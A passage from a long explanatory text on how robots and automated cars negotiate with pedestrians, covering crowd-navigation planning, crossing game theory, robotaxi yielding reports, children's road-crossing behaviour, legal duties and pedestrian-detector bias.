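4. In a dense enough crowd, those places cover the whole floor. The robot stops, or swerves for no good reason.

Trautman showed that better prediction isn't enough. Suppose three friends are walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor, and the planner has a perfect forecast of the paths they are on. The gaps between them are narrower than the robot, so it still has no way through. As more people fill a fixed area, the planner's cost function for the best remaining path rises without limit.

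A person walking towards three friends would keep going, and they would turn their shoulders to let her through. A forecast misses this if it leaves out her effect on them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise treats a model of mutual avoidance as necessary for moving through dense crowds.

Cars can freeze too. Suppose a car needs five clear seconds to get over a crossing without signals outside a station. If people arrive at random at a rate of r per second, and none of them ever pauses for the car, its average wait for a gap of T seconds is

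(e^(rT) − rT − 1) / r

When 12 people cross per minute, the average wait is 3.6 seconds, and with 30 it is 17 seconds. Those waits are reasonable because the people on the crossing have priority. With 60 people per minute, the average wait is 142 seconds. A human driver would creep forward long before that, until somebody paused.

### Predicting people and the car together

One way to put the robot into the forecast is to predict how people will react to whatever path it takes. Trautman rejected this because the planner could then pick any path and assume that everybody would get out of the way, which makes for an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot. The alternative is to treat the robot as one more walker and forecast all the paths at once. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to

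(how likely each path is on its own) × (a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment)

where the factor for a pair at distance d is 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²). Here h sets the size of the space people keep around themselves, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they keep it. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.17 at 30 cm, 0.87 at 1 m and almost exactly 1 at 2 m. Sets of paths that bring people very close together therefore become improbable.

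Invented scores can illustrate the choice in the example of the three friends. If everybody walks straight on, each path is likely on its own (1), but the walkers collide (0.02), so the product is 0.02. A long detour by the robot is unlikely (0.1) but keeps everyone apart (1), so the product is 0.1. If all four shift a little, the paths are fairly likely (0.5) and the gaps acceptable (0.8), so the product is 0.4. The planner picks the small shift, takes the first step and repeats the calculation with new measurements. If the friends do not make room, the measurements soon outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them.

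Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months they recorded 488 runs, in which the robot had to travel 6 m through crowds of five to 30 people. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version of the method did about as well as a human steering by remote control. A planner without cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run described in the thesis, such a robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

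An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected the crowd's behaviour. People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. Many overlooked the first version, so the team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

If a cafeteria robot wrongly expects someone to step aside, it bumps their shin, but a car could break their leg. A car can reasonably use joint prediction to choose its path if it can still stop when the prediction is wrong. At 5 km/h, with the reaction time and braking used earlier, it needs about 55 cm to stop, so it can edge towards a gap it expects to open. This may make the people in front uncomfortable.

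### A crossing game

Game theory describes the same situation with two players and a payoff for each outcome. Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach an unmarked crossing point at the same time. Each can go or give way, and the table gives invented figures for the seconds each loses.

| | Car goes | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | collision | pedestrian 0, car 5 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian 4, car 0 | pedestrian 6, car 6 |

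In the bottom right-hand cell, each waits for the other until one of them gives up. Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone: the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the reverse. The payoffs don't determine which of the two occurs, but a marked crossing does, because both sides then know who goes first.

Without a marking, the pedestrian has to guess. Let q be the chance that the car goes, and let a collision cost her C seconds. Stepping out costs her q × C on average, and waiting costs 4q + 6(1 − q), so she should step out if

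q < 6 / (C + 2)

If C is 10,000, the threshold is about one in 1,700. A human driver may well be looking at a phone, so the pedestrian waits. If she is certain that an automated car always stops, q is zero and she steps out every time. The car loses five seconds each time, so 12 such meetings in a kilometre add a minute to the trip.

Adam Millard-Ball predicted in 2018 that people might take more risks around automated vehicles because they believe these are more cautious and law-abiding than human drivers, according to the summary in Hulse (2022), *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*. Brooks's worry that people would tease the cars rests on the same belief.

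In this game, a car that failed to stop once in 1,700 times would deter pedestrians, but no maker could defend programming a car to do that. Makers can use milder means, such as having the car creep forward or stop close to people, to make pedestrians less sure that it will stop. If the car always stops, this is a bluff, and people will eventually learn that because the fleet repeats it at every corner.

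### How people treat driverless cars

The clearest laboratory evidence is that people do exploit a guarantee. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a self-driving car, and fitted a crossing game to the distances at which the participants gave way. In the best fit, a crash was as bad as losing three seconds. With that value, stepping out in the game above would be worthwhile even if the car was certain to keep going.

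The three-second figure surely understates how much participants wanted to avoid being hit, because it measures their confidence in the car's human safety operator as much as their fear of the car. The operator had an emergency stop and used it three times. Everyone involved in those stops said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. If someone considers a crash as bad as losing 10,000 seconds but thinks the operator will fail only once in 3,300 attempts, the expected loss is about three seconds.

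Hulse's field study observed people who had not volunteered to take part. In 2018, four driverless pods, each with a steward on board, ran at 15 km/h through a space in Greenwich, London, shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Of 66 people who reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% walked behind it and 11% waited. In earlier studies of ordinary traffic, 35–40% waited. More than half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was 10 m away or less, which left them at most about 2.4 seconds.

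People gave way more often when a pod met them along the path. When it approached head-on, 95% moved over, and when it approached from behind, 73% did. One young man deliberately stayed in front of a pod, making it follow him slowly. In a separate survey of 267 people before the trial, respondents thought pedestrians would be at about the same risk around automated vehicles as around ordinary ones.

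Hulse concluded that the evidence did not support Millard-Ball's prediction. The crossing figures seem to fit the prediction better than that conclusion suggests, since far fewer people waited than in ordinary traffic. But the pods were slower than most cars, and Hulse had no human-driven pods on the same path for comparison, so the difference may have nothing to do with the missing driver. The pods were also new, whereas the prediction concerns people who have learned what the vehicles do, and Hulse accepts that pedestrians' behaviour could change with experience.

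In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) review several other studies, whose results conflict with one another. In a 2022 study, people expected fully automated cars to yield more readily and took more risks around them. In a 2020 study, people expected the cars always to stop but behaved no differently around them. In a 2016 experiment with a car that only appeared to be driverless, most people stepped out in front of it without hesitating, but they were more careful when it drove aggressively. If that holds for real robotaxis, assertive driving does deter people, at least at first.

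### What pedestrians respond to

A planner that is to negotiate also needs a model of how people choose their moment. The usual starting point is gap acceptance. The pedestrian judges how long the car will take to arrive and crosses if that seems long enough. Hulse's review found that people rarely accept gaps shorter than two seconds in front of motor vehicles, and more often want at least three. A simple model turns this into a smooth curve, for example

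chance of crossing = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(T − 3.5)))

where T is the time to arrival in seconds. With these invented constants, the chance is 5% at two seconds, 27% at three, 73% at four and 95% at five.

Real people also respond to distance. In a Dutch virtual-reality experiment that Hulse describes, more than half the participants crossed in front of a human-driven car that was four seconds away at 10 km/h, and more than three quarters did at 20 km/h, when the same four seconds put the car 22 m away instead of 11 m. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares its simulated walkers with human data that show the same pattern. This habit is dangerous because a faster car covers the same distance in less time. A car 30 m away arrives in 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h but in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, while someone walking at 1.3 m/s needs 2.7 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane.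 In British data, older adults walk at only 1.11–1.16 m/s, so they need more than three seconds.

Many people also cross one lane at a time instead of waiting for a gap across the whole road. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an observational study of 546 pedestrians at busy junctions in Dhaka, which linked running with this "rolling gap" crossing, wide roads and faster vehicles. People who start to cross do not always continue. In one study that Hulse cites, 41% of those who stepped off the kerb then stopped, and 11% stepped back.

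Pedestrians treat a car's slowing as a signal, which a model based only on gaps cannot represent. When a car brakes steadily to stop at a crossing, its distance divided by its speed is v/(2a), which shrinks towards zero as the car slows. At 1 m/s, with gentle braking of 1 m/s², this ratio is half a second, and the curve above would give a 0.2% chance of crossing. But many people set off at this point, because they can see that the car is stopping. In the human data behind *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, people started to cross sooner when the car braked earlier and when it stopped farther back.

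Braking early can save time for both the car and the pedestrian. Suppose a car doing 30 km/h is 35 m from a crossing where a man is waiting. If it brakes gently at once, and he sees it slowing and sets off after two seconds, he is clear of the lane 2.7 seconds later. The car is then still about 7 m away and doing 13 km/h, so it can drive on without stopping. If it instead brakes later, at 3 m/s², it keeps its full speed for the first 2.8 seconds, and during that time it looks like a car that will not stop. He waits until he is sure, and the car has to come to a halt.

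Pedestrians can mistake a precautionary slowdown for an invitation to cross, so a car that is only being careful should slow differently from one that is giving way. It could drop to 20 km/h well before the crossing and then hold that speed. A steady speed should not suggest that the car is about to stop, but this needs testing with pedestrians.

Pedestrians respond to a vehicle's acceleration as well as its distance and speed. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians gave way more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was within 5 m and moving faster than 9 km/h, and that they were more likely to give way at close range if the vehicle was speeding up. Pedestrians who were already slowing down waited, while those speeding up went ahead.

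These models describe what most people do, so they can be wrong about any one person. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people near the kerb step out within the next two seconds, and a predictor correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 45 people who cross and 95 who do not, so about two out of three warnings are false, and it misses five people who cross. A planner that braked firmly at each warning would be too cautious. It is better to use the predictions for early, gentle changes of speed and keep hard braking for people who have actually moved.

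### Lights, displays and robots

Since the driver's seat is empty, many designers have proposed lights or screens to tell pedestrians what the car will do. The case for these displays depends on how much pedestrians relied on signals from drivers. In studies that Hulse reviews, only 3–4% of pedestrians gestured, spoke or tried to make eye contact, although 17% made hand gestures in a shared station car park in Leeds. Nobody tried to communicate with the pods at the London crossing point. Motamedi and colleagues describe people first reading the vehicle's movement, then looking for a sign from the driver if the situation is still ambiguous. If so, a display matters most in the minority of encounters where the vehicle's movement doesn't make clear what it will do.

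In a survey of 212 people, those who felt safer around automated cars, and who thought they understood them, were more willing to cross in front of one. The paper reporting the survey recommends external displays on that basis, but the survey did not test a display. It also measured only intentions, and its respondents had an average age of 29 and little experience of such cars.

Robots that direct traffic are a more elaborate form of signal, but the evidence for them is thin so far. *ROBOPOL* (Arockiasamy, Comeca and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attempts. One team tested a gesturing virtual driver on the windscreen in virtual reality. Another put a robot on the dashboard of a stationary car, with a human triggering its signals. A third reported results from two participants.

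Their own robot is 165 cm tall and stands at the roadside. It watches for pedestrians with a camera, receives radio messages from approaching vehicles, and gestures to people to wait or cross. In the first demonstration, an electric bicycle that broadcast its position stood in for the car. About 20 people tried a virtual-reality version at a conference, and their comments were mostly favourable. The researchers do not present this as a controlled study, and whether the robot makes crossing safer has not yet been measured.

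Any signal that means "cross" also raises a problem of responsibility, because the car displaying it can't control whether a van overtaking it will stop. A light that means only "this car is stopping" is safer, though a pedestrian in a hurry may not notice the difference.

### From timid to assertive robotaxis

Makers have been trying to make automated vehicles less timid for more than a decade. Fortune (2015) reported that Google, whose project later became Waymo, was changing its cars to cut corners, creep forward at stop signs and pause less often. Human drivers had rear-ended the cars in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars were overcautious. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called them "a little more cautious than they need to be".

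Even so, Waymo's cars kept a reputation for politeness. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that they would always let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. That changed in 2025. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that began rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. Most human drivers do this too, although it technically breaks the rules.

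*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported in December that Waymo was deliberately making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. As an example, Ludwick said that a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, said he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

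### How often they yield

Complaints about cars failing to yield began before the assertive phase. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) summarised a test by Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post at a marked crosswalk he uses in San Francisco. Within a week, Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he was trying to cross. The speed limit there is 35 mph (56 km/h), and many human drivers did not stop either, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*.

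The same cars that yielded to other drivers at junctions were failing to stop for a man on foot. A planner can yield readily to vehicles but not to pedestrians, or the reverse, so timidity is evidently not a single setting.

Fowler's test has no denominator, because he counted failures and not the cars that stopped. Human drivers provide a rough comparison. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) gives the share of drivers who yielded at crossings without signals:

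| Condition | Drivers who yielded |
|---|---|
| Speed limit of 30 mph | 44% |
| Speed limit of 35 mph | 25% |
| Crossing marked with two solid lines | 69% |
| Crossing marked with thick stripes | 29% |
| Unmarked crossing | 10% |
| Oncoming vehicle had yielded | 75% |
| Oncoming vehicle had not yielded | 3% |

A competent and careful driver stops for somebody who is already on a marked crossing. Most human drivers might well have driven past Fowler too at a striped crossing on a 35 mph road, but that would excuse Waymo only if the standard were the average driver.

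The later evidence is mostly a list of incidents. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that CNN's June 2026 investigation included failures to yield and close calls with wheelchair users. Neither that list nor Waymo's reply, that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, gives a yielding rate. One person could easily measure the rate at a crosswalk to within about ten percentage points by trying to cross in front of 100 robotaxis and recording each result. Repeating the count after each software update would show whether the cars were yielding more or less often.

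### Normal driving or pressure on people on foot

The case for assertive driving is partly about safety. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes and found that when the Waymos made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In six crashes, another vehicle rear-ended a yielding Waymo. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped within the crosswalk to give way to a cyclist, who then hit its side. A car that drives like other traffic is easier to predict, and the UN rules forbid unreasonably disrupting traffic. Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

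Those crash figures do not settle the question, because they combine many years of driving and so cannot isolate the effect of a change made in 2025. They also leave out pedestrians who jump back or give up and walk to the next traffic light. In the crossing game, assertiveness works because a collision would harm the pedestrian far more than the car. The passenger saves a few seconds by making the pedestrian wait or frightening them. Older people are affected most, since they need longer gaps and are slower to get out of the way.

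Waymo's stated reasons also apply better to some situations than others. When its car goes round a parked truck or takes its turn at a four-way stop, other drivers only have to accept ordinary traffic behaviour. Neither example justifies yielding less at a marked crossing, where the law already determines who goes first. The rolling start is harder to judge. If the pedestrian has passed and is walking away, a car that moves off slowly can still stop if they stumble. But people nearby see a car accelerating close behind someone, and the next person waiting at the kerb has to work out whether it will stop for her.

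## Children near the road

Gap acceptance and the crossing game both describe a pedestrian who looks at the car, judges when it will arrive and waits if it is too close. Most adults usually do this. Young children often don't look, or they look and misjudge when the car will arrive. A planner can't allow for this by modelling them as short, slow adults, and in simulator tests at the University of Iowa, six-year-olds crossed the road as fast as adults.

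### How children cross

O'Neal, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in perception–action tuning over long time scales*, had children aged 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and a group of adults, cross one lane of virtual traffic. The cars came at 25 mph (40 km/h), two to five seconds apart, and each person crossed 20 times, according to the University of Iowa's *New research shows perceptual judgment, motor skills not fully developed* (2017). Cars struck the six-year-olds on 8% of crossings, the eight-year-olds on 6%, the ten-year-olds on 5% and the twelve-year-olds on 2%, and never hit anyone aged 14 or over. These are not real collision rates, because the virtual cars didn't stop for anybody, but the risk clearly fell with age.

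The main cause was a late first step. Suppose one car follows another by three seconds, and the lane takes 2.1 seconds to cross. An adult who steps off 0.3 seconds after the first car passes has 0.6 seconds to spare, while a child who steps off after 0.8 seconds has 0.1. The twelve-year-olds were late too, but they chose larger gaps than any other group and ended up with as much time to spare as the adults. *How children judge affordances when walking and bicycling across virtual roads* (2023) tested 91 children aged 8 to 14. The eight-year-olds in that study chose larger gaps on a bicycle than on foot, but not large enough to make up for starting late and crossing slowly.

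Children also struggle to judge a car's speed. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* cites work in which 5- to 12-year-olds relied more on a car's distance than on its speed. The geometry doesn't help them. A car that is coming almost straight at a child hardly moves sideways, so the child has to notice its image growing, at a rate of about

w / (v × T²)

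radians per second, where w is the car's width, v its speed and T the time until it arrives. For a car 1.8 m wide and five seconds away, that is 0.5° per second at 30 km/h and half as much at 60 km/h. The faster car looks more like a parked one, and primary-school children need quicker growth than adults before they notice any. A car that approaches slowly is therefore easier for a child to judge, as well as quicker to stop.

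Many young children don't look for traffic when they cross a road. Zeedyk, Wallace and Spry (2002), in *Stop, look, listen, and think*, sent 56 children aged five and six on a treasure trail that crossed two real roads, one of them between parked cars. Sixty per cent left the kerb without stopping. Between 7% and 41% looked for oncoming traffic, depending on the situation. Those who looked were as likely to look in the wrong direction first as in the right one.

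Until about ten, children look but attend to the wrong things. Nicholls, Jean-Charles and colleagues (2019), in *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations*, tracked the eyes of 57 children aged 5 to 15 and 10 adults as they watched 100 short clips of a Swiss road and held down a key whenever they thought they could cross. Adults and children over ten watched the spot where cars came into view. Children aged five to ten watched the pavement when people were on it, and in dense traffic they followed cars that were already close. They also pressed the key more often and for longer than the older participants. The study measured key presses rather than actual crossings, and the clips showed traffic from only one side. The change at about ten comes earlier than in the Iowa simulator, where timing kept improving until 14, so no single age marks when children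 start to cross like adults.

A turned head is therefore weak evidence that a child has seen the car. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Kids and Traffic*, adults noticed an unexpected square on a screen more than 90% of the time, but fewer than 10% of seven- to ten-year-olds did in the harder version of the task. Parents interviewed for *Roadside experiences of parents of children with developmental coordination disorder* said their children turned their heads both ways before crossing without judging the traffic. Parents of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said their children ran straight for wherever they wanted to go.

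There is less evidence on how balls and friends affect children's behaviour near the road. Jodie Plumert, a psychologist on the Iowa team, told Streetsblog USA (2023) that children may chase a ball without pausing to look both ways, but this was an interview comment, not a measurement. *Child Pedestrian Supervision/Guidance* (Thackray and Dueker, 1983), an American government report, found that most pedestrian accidents to children under ten were "dart-outs", usually from between parked cars, and that many happened during play near home. *Effects of Safety Attitudes on Crossing Behaviours of Students Aged 10–18 Years* found that a tolerant attitude to breaking rules was associated with riskier crossing only among students whose friends also approved of taking risks.

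Children's behaviour also depends on where they are going. *An Examination of Child Pedestrian Rule Compliance at Crosswalks around Parks* found that 28% of children observed at crosswalks around Montreal parks changed pace while crossing, and 84% of those sped up towards the park. It cites an earlier study in which 68% of children crossing towards a school did not run. UBC News' *Kids who take risks at play make faster, smarter decisions in traffic* (2026) reports that Norwegian children took more risks in virtual reality than Canadian ones. The comparison is rough, since PsyPost gives the sample as 361 Norwegians and only 63 Canadians, but it is still a reason to measure children's behaviour where the cars will run.

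### Drivers' duties to children

The Highway Code already expects human drivers to take extra care around children. Its hierarchy of road users places the most responsibility on those who can do the most harm, and lists children among the pedestrians most at risk. Another rule says that pedestrians, especially children, may step into the road unexpectedly and that drivers should choose their speed with that in mind.

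*Lessons in liability* (Handy and Howard) explains that an injured child still has to prove negligence. Under the test it quotes from *AB v Main* (2015), a court considers what a reasonably careful driver would have noticed, given common sense and experience of how children behave. The driver must take reasonable precautions if a real risk would have been apparent, but need not take extraordinary precautions against a "mere possibility" of danger. Handy and Howard add that courts should not judge a driver with hindsight or against an ideal driver.

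In *Moore v Poyner* (1975), a six-year-old ran into the road from beside a parked coach, and the English Court of Appeal found the driver not liable. The driver would have had to pass the coach at a crawl to be sure of missing the child, and the judges thought the chance of a child appearing at that moment was too slight to require this. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old stepped out from behind her school minibus on a Scottish country road in fading light. The driver had seen the bus but kept going at about 50 mph, and was liable for not slowing down. The UK Supreme Court cut the girl's compensation by 50% for her own carelessness, after lower courts had cut it by 90% and then 70%, partly because a 13-year-old would find it hard to judge the speed of an approaching car in poor light.

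German law is stricter as written, since section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations requires drivers to exclude any danger to children, people who need help and older people, above all by slowing down and being ready to brake. The Federal Court of Justice has narrowed this duty. Drivers must take special precautions only when a child's behaviour or situation gives some sign of danger, so they need not brake for every child they see.

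In both countries, then, a driver's duty depends on what there was to notice. The maker of an automated car will find it harder to argue that the car detected nothing than a human driver would to argue that they noticed nothing, because the car's sensors record the whole scene. The maker also can't rely too heavily on *Moore v Poyner* because, as with the parked vans, a risk too small for one driver to worry about becomes, across a whole fleet, an accident the maker should expect.

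A proposal at the UN, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would add children "in or adjacent to the roadway" to the examples of safety-relevant objects in the guidance on automated driving. The stated reason is that children can't be expected to respond predictably to vehicle signals, traffic rules or common conventions. If the UN adopts that wording, a manufacturer that applies its adult pedestrian model to children will have to explain why.

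### Cues for caution

A developer can turn "some sign of danger" into a list of cues, each with a response. Here is one possible version.

| Cue | What may follow | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| School start or finish time, a crossing guard, a playground | Children nearby, even if none is in view | Keep to a low speed along the whole stretch |
| Double-parked cars near a school | A child getting out, or running between them | Slow further and move out if there is room |
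| A child on the pavement who is running, playing or facing a friend across the road | A run without looking | Assume the run starts now, and set speed by distance |
| A ball rolling into the road | A child behind it | Brake gently at once, and stay slow after the ball has gone |
| An adult shouting or running towards the road | A child whom the adult can see and the car cannot | The same as for a ball |
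| A child in the road | A fall, or a turn back | Stop, and stay stopped until the child is off the road |

The first two cues need only a map, a clock and ordinary object detection. They were also present when a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026. The federal regulator noted that it was drop-off time and that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Sometimes the law depends on such a cue. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* gives the limit outside that school as 15 mph "when children are present", so a car that fails to recognise a child there will also get the speed limit wrong.

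To follow the ball rule, the car has to keep track of a ball after losing sight of it. A ball can cross the road and roll under a parked car several seconds before a child follows it, and a planner that reacts only to visible objects would speed up again just as the child ran out. Responding to a shouting adult is harder, because the car needs microphones and some way to tell alarm from a greeting. If it can't tell them apart, it can slow down for both, since slowing down for a greeting does little harm.

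### Speed, distance and readiness to brake

For a child in plain view, the planner can use the same test as for the man behind the van, and ask whether the car could stop before the child reached its path. If the child is d metres from that path and could run at u metres per second, and the car reacts in t seconds and brakes at a, its highest safe speed is

v = a × (d/u − t)

With the same braking (7 m/s²) and reaction time (0.3 s) as before, this gives:

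| Child's distance from the car's path | Highest speed if the child runs at 3 m/s | Highest speed if the child runs at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | under 1 km/h | none |
| 2 m | 9 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 3 m | 18 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 4 m | 26 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 5 m | 34 km/h | 24 km/h |

For a child who runs at 3 m/s, each extra metre between the car and the child helps about as much as driving 8 km/h slower. When the oncoming lane is empty, moving over is therefore often better than slowing down, and doing both is better still.

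The formula also gives a meaning to the German phrase "ready to brake". A human driver lifts a foot off the accelerator and holds it over the brake. A car can build up brake pressure in advance so that the brakes act sooner. Each tenth of a second saved allows a speed 2.5 km/h higher at the same level of safety, whatever the child's distance.

A planner cannot apply the table to every child on every pavement, because a car doing 50 km/h would have to stay almost 7 m away and most city pavements are much closer than that. It should use the cues to decide when the table applies. A ten-year-old walking by the shopfronts with a parent gives little sign of danger, and the car can pass at a moderate speed with a wide gap. If the same child breaks into a run, or sees a friend across the road, the planner should switch to the table. Passing the child who is walking with a parent still carries some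 risk, and the developer should state how much in the safety case.

### What false alarms cost

Slowing gently when there turns out to be no danger causes little delay. Driving 100 m past a school at 15 km/h instead of 30 takes an extra 12 seconds, worth 5 pence at £15 an hour. If hitting a child would mean a loss of £250,000, the same invented figure as for the woman with the phone, slowing is worthwhile whenever it reduces the risk of a collision by more than one in five million. If four drivers behind are also delayed, the threshold rises to one in a million. It is hard to argue that the risk is smaller than that outside a school at half past eight in the morning. At midnight it may well be smaller on the same road, so the rule should include the time of day.

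Abrupt false alarms can cause crashes. In August 2026 an empty Waymo in Denver stopped suddenly in the middle of the street, and three human-driven vehicles behind it crashed into one another, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026). Police did not blame the Waymo and cited one of the drivers for following too closely, but the crash would not have happened without the stop. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) complained that Waymos freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

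The advice for uncertain predictions therefore applies to these cues too. The car should slow gently for a vague cue, such as a playground sign, and brake hard only for a child who is moving towards its path.

### Do detectors miss children more often?

All of this assumes that the car detects the child. Tests suggest that detectors, the software that finds people in camera images, are more likely to miss children than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that 82% of the methods it compared, including all of the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. The paper gives the average difference as 0.04 percentage points, but this is probably a mistake for 4. One cause it suggests is that children are rare in the training images, partly because they are in school when researchers film from cars. Another is that children are harder to detect because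 they are small and often run or bend down.

The gap between children and adults was much wider in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which ran eight detectors on four sets of images. The miss rate for children was on average about 20 percentage points higher than for adults, and it was significantly higher in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set.

A car takes many images of each person, but a detector that misses someone in one image is likely to miss them in the next. Suppose a detector misses 30% of adults and 50% of children in any one image, and the car takes ten images in half a second. If misses were independent, the detector would miss an adult in all ten images about once in 170,000 cases, and a child about once in 1,000. The real rates would be higher for both, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next.

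More recent tests provide little evidence about age. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a newer general detector, but compared poses and hidden body parts, not ages. Hiding a person's legs hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. This is a concern for children near parked cars, which hide the legs first. Cascade R-CNN, an older design than YOLOv12, performed best, so it isn't safe to assume that newer detectors have closed the gap for children.

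These were all research detectors working from camera images. Robotaxis like Waymo's also have lidar and radar, which can detect a small solid object even when the software can't classify it. Robotaxis probably do better, but outsiders can't check by how much unless the companies publish miss rates by age. Regulators could reasonably ask for those rates in the safety case. Plumert suggested that developers train on lots of images of short people running out in front of cars.

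### Recognising a child or assuming one

A developer can have the car apply its rules for children only to people it recognises as children, or to everyone it can't confidently classify as an adult. Under the first policy, the car trusts a misclassified child to behave like an adult, whereas under the second it gives a misclassified adult extra room.

Suppose a car passes 1,000 people at the kerb, of whom 100 are young children. A recogniser that correctly flags 95% of the children and wrongly flags 2% of the adults would miss five children and slow the car for 18 adults. A more cautious policy might miss one child and slow the car for 180 adults. If each slowdown takes three seconds, the cautious policy adds about eight minutes in total, and the car slows for four more children. These rates are invented, but the slowdowns would have to be very long or very frequent before relying on the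 recogniser looked better.

Applying the cautious policy to everyone under 150 cm is crude, but it works better than it sounds. The limit would include nearly every child up to ten and only about half of twelve-year-olds. In the Iowa simulator, however, twelve-year-olds had as much time to spare as adults. The limit would also include some short adults, many frail older people and almost everyone in a wheelchair. This is hardly a fault, because the German rule protects older people and those who need help alongside children.

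Height alone is not enough to tell a child from an adult when the car detects only part of a person, such as the top of a head above a bonnet. It is then sensible to assume the person is a child, since more of a standing adult would usually be visible. The car should keep that assumption until it has enough evidence to drop it, rather than reclassifying the person with every image.

### A fall in Noe Valley

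A car that detects a child and stops in time can still leave her parents convinced that it nearly killed her. On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell on the crosswalk. By his account, reported by Maxwell, a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the junction just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her pushchair to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it.

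The two accounts disagree about the order of events, but both could be honest. Suppose the car was travelling at 10 km/h when it began to respond. It would have needed 1.4 m to stop, so if it stopped 4 m from the girl, it was never close to hitting her. But it would have been 5.4 m from her when it responded, less than two seconds away at that speed. A person needs about 1.5 seconds to react, so a father who waited to see whether the car would brake would have been too late to do anything. Fisher noticed the car's display showing that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop.

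A specification therefore needs one requirement for avoiding contact and another for the margin. The first is the familiar requirement that the car must always be able to stop before reaching the child. The simplest rule for the second is that a car standing at a junction doesn't move off while a small child is on the crossing in front of it. This is stricter than the rolling start that Waymo's cars now make when an adult has almost cleared the road, because a toddler may fall or turn back, and a parent may run back after her. The rule would delay the car by a few seconds per crossing, on a street that San Francisco has set aside as a "Slow Street" for people walking and cycling.

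When the car is already moving, the margin has to be a number, and nobody seems to have measured what parents accept. A maker could show parents recordings of a car approaching a child on a crossing, ask them to press a button when they would step in, and then require its cars to begin slowing visibly before the point where most parents pressed. The result would depend on what people are used to, and a parent who has just seen a news report about robotaxis would probably press early. This is a reason to repeat the test, since the margin is meant to suit the people on the street as they are.

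Collision records leave out such cases, as well as those in which pedestrians jump back. In 2023 San Francisco supervisors watched a video of a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, accelerating towards two women and two children on a crosswalk, braking briefly and swerving round them, The Frisc reported. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also investigated a claim that a Cruise car had nearly hit a seven-year-old after failing to yield to his family, according to NBC Bay Area (2024). The Noe Valley case entered one public record because a father complained. It appears in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, as an AI-written entry headed *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026). A maker that wanted to count such cases would have to search its own logs for every time a car moved towards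 a small child on a crossing.

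## Animals on the road and under the car

Everyone agrees that a car should wait for a toddler on a crossing, even if parents and manufacturers differ on the margin, but people disagree about what it should do for a cat. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which animals the car should respond to, what it should do for each, and how much risk to people is acceptable to protect an animal.

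### Hazards, property and creatures that suffer

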